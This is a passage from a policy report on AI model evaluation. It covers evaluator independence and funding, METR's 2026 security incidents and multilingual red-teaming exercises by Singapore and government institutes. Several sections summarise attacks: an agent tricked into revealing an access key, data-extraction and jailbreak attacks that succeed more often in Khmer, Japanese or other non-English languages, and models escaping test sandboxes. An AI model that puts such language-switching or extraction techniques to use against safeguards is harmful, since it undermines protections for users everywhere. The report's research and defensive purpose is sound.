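- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Redactions are time-limited and protect only interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
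- Developers don't retaliate against evaluators, whose funding is secure even if their findings are unflattering.
- Evaluators get the same access as a developer's own senior risk assessors, apart from customers' sensitive data.

Several signatories, including Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, run organisations that would do this work. Others come from well outside that group, such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, who is known for research on bias in facial recognition. The conditions therefore have support beyond the evaluators themselves, but they are voluntary.

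None of the main safeguards deals with all four problems:

| Safeguard | Shared funders | Staff ties | Access by goodwill | Shared methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest policy | partly | partly | no | no |
| Full editorial control | no | no | partly | no |
| Several evaluators per developer | if their funders differ | if their backgrounds differ | partly | if their methods differ |
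| Pooled or public funding | mostly | no | no | indirectly |

Conflict-of-interest policies work best on interests a person can list, such as shares or a former job, but do little about hopes of future benefits. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A stricter version could require major donors to declare such stakes and staff to report job approaches during an evaluation and for a year afterwards.

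Editorial control protects the report an evaluator is writing now, but the developer can still invite somebody else next time. The letter's condition on retaliation may therefore matter more, though it is hard to enforce because a company can always give another reason for not renewing an agreement.

Having several evaluators makes it harder for a company to hide a finding and easier to notice when one evaluator is too lenient. OpenAI's four assessors are a step in this direction, although they mostly examine different things. A developer that picks all its evaluators can still avoid whoever was toughest last time. A regulator or an independent board could assign at least one instead, preferably from outside the usual training programmes.

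Pooled funding makes an evaluator less dependent on any particular donor, if the pool has many contributors and someone else decides who gets the money. A law could also require developers to pay into a pool in proportion to their size. If ten companies each paid $5 million a year, the pool would receive $50 million annually, more than twice what METR would spend on salaries if it paid all 35 of its staff its top advertised salary. Existing pools are less neutral than they sound because a few very rich donors can dominate them.

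Public funding would end evaluators' dependence on private donors but give politicians more influence. The American testing centre has stopped publishing its research, so evaluators who depended on US government money would hardly be safer from pressure. A mix of public and private money seems better than either alone, because an evaluator could then survive losing one funder.

Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill need a right of access more than they need money or disclosure. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to require access to general-purpose models. Private evaluators in the United States have no such power, and conflict-of-interest policies cannot give it to them.

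### The case for a small pool

An evaluator that works with several developers learns faster than one that sees a single company. METR could compare how four companies monitored their internal agents, then apply what it had learned to the Hugging Face investigation and its work at Anthropic. If four new organisations had each examined one company, none could have compared all four, and each would have made beginner's mistakes.

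Evaluators in a close-knit field find it easier to agree on standards. METR contributed to AEF-1 and to STREAM, another standard for evaluation methods. When evaluators disclose the same things, developers and regulators can compare their reports more easily. But evaluators are then writing their own rules, and a mistake in a shared standard affects everyone who follows it. It seems safer to standardise what evaluators must disclose than which tests they must run.

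Secrecy is the strongest practical reason to keep the number of evaluators small. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips. These precautions take time that a tiny organisation would struggle to spare.

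Even so, METR had two near-misses in the spring of 2026. In March, an attacker stole an access key from a personal cloud server where a researcher was running AI agents. An AI-written app on the server had a flaw that silently switched off its login, exposing it to the internet for several days. The attacker got an agent to reveal the key, then used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of usage.

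According to METR (2026), nobody noticed the theft sooner because it looked much like the organisation's normal evaluations, which use huge numbers of tokens and produce many odd error messages. The developer was also providing the tokens free, so there was no bill and no natural spending limit. The incident gives some idea of how valuable free tokens are to an organisation that takes no money from AI companies.

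The attack in May was more deliberate. Someone warned METR that hackers, apparently after money, were targeting it and might want access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent fraudulent messages to staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally put some sensitive model data into a database behind its public transcript viewer, where a bug could have exposed it. An independent researcher found the bug and received a bounty. The attackers had probed the same entry point but, as far as METR can tell, never found the bug.

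METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. It has since hired a head of security, plans to add a full-time security engineer, and makes more use of an outside security firm. Two security staff are about 6% of a 35-person organisation but 20% of a team of ten.

More evaluators also mean more places where secrets can leak. If each had a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 5% with one evaluator and about 40% with ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The 5% is invented for illustration, and the calculation leaves out the damage from each breach. That damage is probably greater in a concentrated field, because one successful attack on METR could expose secrets from several developers.

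Shared secure facilities would be a good compromise. Small teams with different funders and methods could examine a model on the same protected computers, at a government institute or at the developer. They would save much of the cost of guarding secrets without merging.

### Financial auditing with four big firms

Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG audit nearly all of the largest listed companies in the United States and Britain. Researchers have studied for years whether this harms audit quality, and their findings conflict.

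Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013), in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?*, compared audit markets in 42 countries. Clients of the Big Four accounting firms reported higher-quality earnings in countries where the four together had more of the market, but lower-quality earnings where one or two of the four dominated the others.

Two studies of auditing in American cities reached conflicting results. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012), in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*, found that auditors in more concentrated markets were more tolerant of clients who adjusted their accounts to meet analysts' forecasts. Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013), in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, found that companies had to correct their published accounts more often where auditors faced more competition. One plausible reason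 is that a company with many auditors to choose from can look for a lenient one. AI developers could do the same if there were more evaluators and developers still chose their own.

These results are only a loose guide to AI. Financial auditors work to detailed standards, while AI evaluators have few agreed ones. Researchers can also count audit failures, because wrong accounts often come to light later, but a flaw that an AI evaluator misses may never become public.

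The law also puts financial auditors in a much stronger position than AI evaluators. A listed company can change its auditor but must have one. In the United States, a public board inspects audit firms, and a firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. No public body inspects METR, Apollo or Transluce, and a researcher could leave any of them and start at a developer within days.

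Auditing also shows what can happen when a small pool shrinks further. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, leaving four large firms instead of five. In 2005, American prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters, but they settled instead of putting the firm on trial. Many observers thought they did so partly because they feared leaving only three. A government that relied on METR for most of its evidence about frontier models would find it similarly hard to disqualify METR after a serious mistake.

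## What testing by a few countries misses

Testers find the failures they know how to recognise. A team in London or Berkeley will write most of its tests in English and judge the answers by the laws and harms it knows. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Tests for advanced cyber risks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks are especially likely to be in English.

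A Thai bank's chatbot shows what English tests can miss. Kasikornbank's technology arm built it to explain staff benefits, and testers tried it in English, Thai, Thai written in Latin letters, and a mixture of Thai and English. When they asked in Thai about shares on the Stock Exchange of Thailand, it named specific securities in a way that could pass for investment advice, according to Singapore officials in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026). A tester in California would probably not have asked the question in Thai or known how a Thai regulator would see the answer.

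Hiring immigrants solves only part of this problem. In a joint test by several governments in 2025, Canada's institute supplied the Cantonese speaker, who judged the answers by Canadian law. One prompt used T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test for copyright violation, but Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there. In Britain, where copyright normally lasts 70 years after the author's death, the same prompt would have been a fair test.

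### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has twice invited testers from across Asia to try the same models in English and in their own languages. The first challenge, in November 2024, drew 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine countries, including China, India, Japan and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) lists four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's SEA-LION.

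The testers were looking for stereotypes that a model might produce in everyday use, so they were required to write as ordinary users, not as hackers. Before testing, each country's experts voted on the biases that mattered most to them. The organisers started from a well-known American benchmark but found that its nine categories of bias weren't enough. Indian experts ranked caste first, which the benchmark lacks. The benchmark does cover age, but the Vietnamese experts were worried about prejudice against the young.

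Testers need local knowledge to notice some failures. One tester asked a model for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug offences. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug offender a Malay name, which matched local stereotypes about each group. A tester who didn't know which group each name suggested would have missed the stereotyping and thought the story harmless.

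Testers flagged answers they thought were biased, and trained annotators decided whether they were right. In the in-person challenge, annotators confirmed 49.2% of 829 flagged answers in English and 67.2% of 1,380 in regional languages. Nobody counted the answers that testers left unflagged, so these percentages don't measure how often the models gave biased answers. Some of the gap between English and regional languages could come from stricter or more lenient graders, because IMDA's staff and associates graded the English answers, while each country's annotator graded those in its language. The prompts also differed between models. I put more weight on the kinds of bias the testers found than on the 18-point difference.

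In the second challenge, in January 2026, more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to get protected data out of seven simulated apps. Each app hid a secret string of text, and an attempt succeeded only if the tester found it, which left less room to dispute the grading than in the first challenge. The apps ran on SEA-LION or Google's Gemma 3, both open-weight models far smaller than frontier models.

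IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the attacks into four types. Three of them worked more often in regional languages than in English, succeeding in 53% of attempts versus 22%, 59% versus 48%, and 47% versus 46%. The fourth type, which relied on social and cultural cues, worked less often in regional languages, at 26% versus 38%. The same people tested the same seven apps in both languages, so practice in one may have helped them in the other.

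Weaknesses also differed between regional languages. Vietnamese testers solved their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but their approach worked much less well on the Malay apps. In the most extreme case in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a tester needed over an hour to extract data from an app in English but got it immediately in Khmer. This was only one tester and one app, but a team without a Khmer speaker would have recorded only the English result.

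### The joint test of ten languages

Government testing institutes have tried to fill these gaps by combining their language skills. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial in November 2024, which Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes as a proof of concept. According to a summary by Korea AISI, the trial showed that multilingual testing was possible but that the institutes needed to align their methods.

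The next exercise was much larger. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). They translated over 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks.

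On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. English scored slightly higher than most languages, and every language came within about 10 to 15 points of it. On privacy, though, English trailed the best-scoring language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. For at least one of them, only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable. In its own test, Japan's institute found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, compared with 33% and 23% for the other model.

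Averages also hide differences in what the models advised. When a prompt asked what to do about a neighbour making unlicensed guns, the English answer said to avoid contact and tell the authorities, while the Farsi answer suggested talking to the neighbour.

An AI model graded all the answers as well, and the institutes compared its verdicts with those of their own staff:

| Language | Answers on which human and automated grades differed |
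|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

The usual cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The automated grader often passed these answers because of the warning.

On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, the automated grader's only serious errors were accepting answers that human graders rejected. Human graders rejected 81 of the first model's answers, while the automated grader rejected 41. For the second model, the numbers were 30 and 11. A report based only on automated grades would have put the failure rates at about 10% and 3%, rather than the human graders' 20% and 7.5%. The human graders could see the automated verdicts while they worked, which may have made the two sets of grades more alike.

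Most results come from a single run with few annotators, and one person graded all the Farsi. Automated grading has also improved since, at least in some settings. But the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that never checked the automated grader against people, and one in which agreement was especially low for Bengali and Odia. Testers are most tempted to rely on automated grades in languages they cannot read, where they are also least likely to notice mistakes.

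The institutes have since moved on to AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) covers data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks, and adds Hindi to the languages tested.

### Models that fail more often in English

The largest of these studies found that safeguards did not simply get weaker the further a language was from English, so testers can't adjust results by a standard amount based on that distance. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) put 315 prompts to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models in ten languages. They tried 61 combinations of model and settings and collected ten answers to each prompt, about 1.9 million in all.

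In 22 of the 61 combinations of model and settings, including every Grok and DeepSeek combination, the model gave unsafe answers most often in English. Across the Grok models, 22.0% of English answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of Bengali answers. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The count of 22 exaggerates how common it is for English to be the worst language, because the same model appears several times with different settings, and 20 of the 22 seem to come from about five models. But English was also worst in 22 of 53 combinations with a second set of prompts, this time including some GPT ones.

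To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from the design of school exams:

Chance of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts that for its performance in a particular language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty the prompt has in that language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. For example, if α is 1, θ is 2 and everything else is 0, the model answers safely 88% of the time. If τ rises to 1, that falls to 73%.

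Large values of τ identify prompts that a native speaker should check. Some came from translation errors, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car". Native speakers checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable flaws in 11%. They also examined 30 prompts with perfect translations but extreme values of τ, and judged that 12 had a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI. The sample is small, and translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Still, if a tester translates an American test without checking it, the results may reflect errors in the translation.

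### Who decides what to measure

Translating a test doesn't add harms that the original left out, so it matters who writes the originals. *Whose fairness?* measures this for research on AI bias. It covers 692 papers from 52 countries and separates general work on fairness from applications such as health care. The general work supplies many of the definitions and benchmarks that the applied fields use. The United States' share is also highest in the general work, at 58.3% of papers by first author, compared with 45.2% in health.

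The study measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one holder has everything. For first-authored papers, it is 0.78 across countries but only 0.39 across institutions. Leadership is therefore spread over many institutions, most of them in a few countries.

Influence is more concentrated than authorship. The 692 papers have an average of 93.5 citations each, but the median is 9. The three most cited papers have about 14,500 in total, more than a fifth of all the citations. A researcher in Nepal or Kenya who wants to publish on bias will probably start from definitions in a few papers like these.

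The study draws on English-language databases, which exaggerates the imbalance by an unknown amount. It also doesn't prove that methods from a few countries work worse elsewhere. The missing caste category in Singapore's challenge is more direct evidence of a gap, though only for one benchmark.

### Whether the gravest risks are the same everywhere

Testers are scarce, and one could reasonably argue that cyberattacks and biological weapons matter far more than caste bias and bad investment advice, which are unlikely to kill thousands of people. One could also argue that cyberattacks and biological weapons work the same way in every country, so a few excellent teams should test for them on everyone's behalf. A flaw in a widely used operating system is as exploitable in Nairobi as in New York, and a virus infects people whatever language they speak.

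This is largely right about what a model can do. But even there, tests in English can understate the danger, because some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

That argument is much less convincing for safeguards. An attacker can choose the language, and translation software is free. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Khmer, people in Britain are at risk as well as people in Cambodia, so Khmer-speaking testers would help protect both.

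The harm an answer does can also depend on where it is used. Evaluators of weapons risks try to measure uplift, meaning how much further someone gets with the model than without it. An answer that would be low-risk elsewhere may be a real help to an attacker in a country with weak controls on biological materials. The same answer gives more uplift to someone who could not have found the information in their own language.

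| Risk | How much it depends on the place | What local testers add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software used worldwide | hardly at all | little beyond extra staff |
| A model escaping its developer's control | hardly at all | little |
| Help with making a pathogen | the biology doesn't; controls and the user's alternatives do | a realistic estimate of uplift |
| Attacks on a national payment or power system | a great deal | knowledge of the system |
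| Getting past a model's safeguards | varies by language and by model | native speakers |
| Fraud, data leaks, unlawful advice and stereotypes | a great deal | knowledge of law and culture |

People who are both fluent in the language and expert in a field such as virology are hard to find. Export controls may limit who can see the test questions, and every extra translator is another person who could leak them.

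But local testers may not need to ask the most dangerous questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models refuse different kinds of harmful request mainly through a shared mechanism, so a model that refuses one kind generally refuses others. Testers in Phnom Penh could check refusals with less sensitive requests and report any weaknesses to a team cleared for weapons work. This would miss some failures. The shared mechanism was less clear in the second set of prompts, and the prompts with the largest language-specific gaps tended to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons.

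### Using foreign models without being able to test them

Most governments will depend on models from companies that have no reason to give them early access. These governments can learn from published reports roughly what a model can do and which kinds of safeguard tend to fail, but little about how the model behaves in languages nobody tested. Developers also keep their most dangerous tests private, for good reason, so outsiders may not be able to find out whether anyone ran them in Thai or Kiswahili.

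A government can do much more with open-weight models, because it can write tests around its own laws and repeat them as often as it likes. Singapore's GovTech does something similar. Its *Responsible AI Bench* takes some of its prompts from web forums in Singlish, the local form of English, and tests models in four Singaporean settings.

But results from an open-weight model don't carry over to a company's closed one, as the differences between Grok and GPT show. Even for the same model, testing the weights alone doesn't show how well the finished product's filters work. A government can query a closed product as a customer, as Zhang and colleagues did. This shows whether the product refuses, but usually not whether the model or a filter was responsible.

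Suppose a Kenyan ministry wants a chatbot that answers in Kiswahili. The joint exercise found that the two models it tested differed by up to 31 percentage points in that language, depending on the type of harm. Vij and colleagues do not say which model did better. Both models are open-weight and the prompts are public, so the ministry could rerun the test to find out, if it had someone to grade the answers. If it preferred a closed model, it could send the same prompts to the public version, but it would have to rely on the company's account of how the next version behaves.

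## How expertise is passed between countries

A Kenyan ministry that wanted help testing a chatbot in Kiswahili could turn to other governments. Kenya belongs to an international network of institutes that test AI, and the United Nations and China both offer developing countries more general help with AI. They call this capacity building, which means helping a country or institution gain the people, tools and access to do a task itself. Very little of the capacity building that the UN and China offered in 2026 concerned testing or security. Organisers mostly report how many people attended or how many countries signed, which doesn't show whether anyone can now run an evaluation.

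### The network of government institutes

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to UK AISI. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

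A press release from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, says the network dropped "safety" from its name to reflect long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) adds that members wanted to concentrate on testing methods. That fits what the network does, but politics probably played a part too. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, and governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to measure it. NIST, the American centre's parent body, also writes of wanting to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence."

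In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds on American guidance, so the American centre has helped to shape other countries' methods while losing staff at home. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, store logs and fix common bugs. It also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Beginners easily get this wrong, and may report that a model can't break into a server when it only ran out of time or lacked a tool.

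Three members published shorter advice. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of only the model inside, and Canada's wrote about what evaluators should disclose. France advised evaluators short of time, computing power, access or expertise to work out first which decision a test will inform, who will make that decision and which results would change it. It also advised them to start with a light test and go deeper only if that test finds something. The Kenyan ministry, for example, needs to know which chatbot gives more unlawful advice in Kiswahili, so it could skip testing whether either can find flaws in a web browser.

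The next guides will focus especially on AI agents. None of this gives a member access to unreleased models, so each institute still has to negotiate that access with developers.

The network also leaves out much of the world's expertise. Neither China nor India is a member, though researchers in both publish a great deal on attacking and defending machine-learning systems. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts and officials at a July 2026 discussion generally wanted independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes.

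### Joint tests and exchanges of staff

In a joint test, each institute contributes staff time, a language or a set of tasks. In return, it gets results it could not have produced alone, and its staff run a test alongside more experienced colleagues. The network's exercises began with a proof of concept, expanded to ten languages and then moved on to AI agents, so the institutes have at least been able to build on earlier rounds.

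A newcomer can join cheaply by supplying native speakers to grade answers. But people who only translate and grade will not learn to design a test. If the larger institutes always choose the risks and write the prompts, the smaller institutes will still depend on them for the next test. Rotating the lead designer role would help, though some tests would be slower and clumsier.

Secondments, in which staff temporarily work for another institute, pass on skills that are hard to write down, such as how to tell a broken test from a weak model. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* provides for talent exchanges between the two countries' institutes and between nongovernmental organisations, and for joint work on testing tools. Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic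 of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) announces a similar agreement to share methods, tools and information about risks.

These are promises to cooperate, and neither pair of countries seems to have published how many people moved. Visitors without security clearance will also miss some of the work that is hardest to learn elsewhere.

### Courses and research grants

The International Programme on AI Evaluation's *Open Problems in AI Evaluation* comes from a specialist course with a 2026 cohort. It lists 39 general problems, and the course's organisers have built a platform where people can propose others and say which matter most. A researcher in a country without a testing institute could use the platform to argue for better tests in Kiswahili, for example.

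Most international courses are much broader. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes an AI Skills Coalition that teaches business leaders, officials, students and others to use AI, giving priority to developing countries. Its website also describes a year-long project that taught Mongolian police to investigate human trafficking with AI and publicly available information. This was security training, but it didn't teach the police how to find where AI fails.

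Grants can reach people who don't work for an institute. The Canadian AI Safety Institute funds Canadian and foreign experts through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. A grant typically produces papers and a few experienced researchers. It may leave nothing behind in the researcher's country when the money runs out, especially if no local employer wants to hire a tester. The funder also chooses the research questions, and a Canadian committee may reasonably have different priorities from a Kenyan regulator.

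### Inspect as a shared tool

AISI released Inspect as open-source software in 2024, so anyone can use and change it. Its users include several national institutes and METR, which switched from its own software.

A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the questions or tasks, usually with the right answers. The solver is the procedure the model follows, which can be a single prompt or an agent that uses tools for hours. The scorer marks the result by comparing text, running code or using another AI model to grade it. Because the parts are separate, a team can switch models without rewriting the test.

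The Kenyan ministry could ask a local lawyer to write 300 questions about tenancy law in Kiswahili. Inspect would send them to two chatbots, record every answer and produce a score for each chatbot. At two minutes an answer, a native speaker could grade all 600 in 20 hours. The ministry could also run ready-made tests from a public library, including Cybench, the hacking test. A team in London could then repeat the ministry's tests with the same settings to see whether it gets the same results.

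Running the software is easier than interpreting its results. Suppose the first chatbot gives 18 bad answers out of 300 and the second gives 12, for failure rates of 6% and 4%. A hurried official might buy the second, even though a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the two chatbots were equally good and their errors were unrelated. Inspect can calculate the statistical uncertainty, but someone has to know to account for it when comparing the chatbots.

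Inexperience could also be dangerous. Inspect can confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands shouldn't affect anything outside, but someone has to set up the sandbox properly. Companies with far more experience than a new government team have had models reach the internet from test environments and break into other organisations' systems. The new engineering playbook AISI showed at the Seoul meeting may help, but a beginner would still be wise to have an experienced tester check the setup before running a hacking agent.

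Inspect doesn't provide access to unreleased models either. An error in a popular test could also mislead many institutes at once, though this is less of a worry than with secret software because anyone can read the code and correct it.

### Access to computing power and models

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI that Tanner and colleagues report. All other countries share the remaining 10% or so. Sending a few hundred questions to a chatbot takes very little computing power, but examining the internals of the largest open-weight models, or retraining them to see whether their safeguards can be removed, takes much more.

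Developers can offer access directly. Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation* describes an agreement under which Anthropic shares findings about its models' abilities with Australia's AI Safety Institute and carries out joint safety evaluations. Anthropic also promised Australian research institutions A$3 million in credits for using its models in subjects such as genomics and disease diagnosis, so the part of the deal with a stated value mainly concerns general use.

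Such access lasts only while the company and its government allow it. At the July discussion, speakers said many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on chip and AI supply chains, wanted reassurance about future access to American models. The US government had recently held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

An open-weight model is a more reliable basis for a testing programme, because a team that has downloaded it can keep testing the same version for years. One participant in the discussion suggested that China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing such models than through diplomacy. For testers this is probably right, even if the companies released the models to win customers.

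### The United Nations

The UN set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to review evidence. Its 40 members come from all the UN's regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report, in July 2026, covered seven areas, from the economy to security and human rights. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. A government without people who can test AI models could use the report to decide which risks to worry about, but the panel does not test models for anyone.

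Ministers and officials then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states could take part, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the four themes.

The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. ITU reported that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. These priorities would largely overlap if governments wanted help with testing, but most seem to have wanted other things. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists connectivity, computing power, data and skills among the gaps that delegates discussed.

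The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue work with the scientific panel to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models. CADE's list of recurring themes doesn't include such a framework. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

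A separate Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building began the day before the Dialogue. Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed its framework, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). Saudi Arabia and Kenya had started the initiative after a UN advisory body recommended it. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a session about the network in New Delhi, where an Indian official talked about teaching AI in every university course and to schoolchildren from the third grade. This teaching may produce some testers, but that could take fifteen years.

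The largest sum under discussion is the $3 billion that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for in February 2026 for a Global Fund on AI (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). One percent of that would pay for the American testing centre for three years. The UN text of his speech lists skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" as uses for the money, but does not mention testing. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of any pledge or payment.

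An earlier UN report looked for voluntary ways to fund AI capacity building. The options include contributions from digital asset exchanges, bonds backed by donors' future payments, and debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI capacity, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

Other UN work has started, but it mostly helps countries to adopt AI. In September, *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies) introduced a method for writing national AI strategies. Lesotho was the first country to use it, and began with how to get computing power with limited energy and water. The UN's development agency is working with the African Development Bank on a programme to raise productivity (UNDP, 2026). A government short of electricity can reasonably put computing power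 and productivity before red-teaming, but it will then be using models that nobody has tested for its conditions.

### China's training plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. Split equally among 130 countries, that is about eight places each a year, and some might be for seminars lasting only a few days. Xi also promised centres for applying AI, run with six groupings including the African Union and BRICS, and help for 30 countries with an AI weather-warning system. Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) doesn't break the places down by subject, so some could be in security, but everything else Xi promised concerns using AI.

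The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more signed by the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

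*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body. RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. WAICO's objectives include promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Its standards work could cover testing, but it has announced no testing programme.

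Outsiders disagree about how much WAICO matters. Some people at the July discussion thought it was mostly for show and complained that few African countries had joined, although by Stan's count they were a third of the founders. The researcher Veronika Blablová notes in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little is known about WAICO's funding or how it will work. She thinks it mostly brings into an institution what China was already doing with individual countries.

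China made its most relevant offer in July, when the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate AI models. China already has dozens of safety evaluations to contribute, but the offer is so far only an invitation.

### Whether any of this has produced testers

| Effort | How much concerns testing or security | Results reported so far |
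|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | nearly all | joint tests and one guide |
| UN scientific panel | part of a broad review | one report |
| Geneva Dialogue | one theme in four | attendance and a summary |
| UN-backed network of centres | little, if any | signatures |
| Proposed UN fund | not on the list of uses | none |
| China's training places | unspecified | none |
| WAICO | possibly through standards | signatures |
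| Chinese evaluation initiative | nearly all | an invitation |

None of these efforts seems to have published how many trainees later got jobs as testers, or named an institute that exists because of its help. The figure of 400 British civil servants trained on frontier AI also measures attendance. Most of the UN and Chinese programmes are only months old, so the lack of graduates in testing jobs is not yet a failure, but it would be a failure if nobody had tracked whether graduates got such jobs by 2028.

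The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, asked in Geneva for financing and measurable progress. The UN's financing report suggests one way to get both, which is to pay grants only when recipients reach agreed results. For testing, a donor could make one payment when a new team repeats a published evaluation without help and gets a similar answer. A second payment could depend on whether the people who repeated the evaluation were still working there two years later. Such conditions would favour countries that already have decent universities and computers, so the poorest would need some money up front.

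### Objections to training more countries

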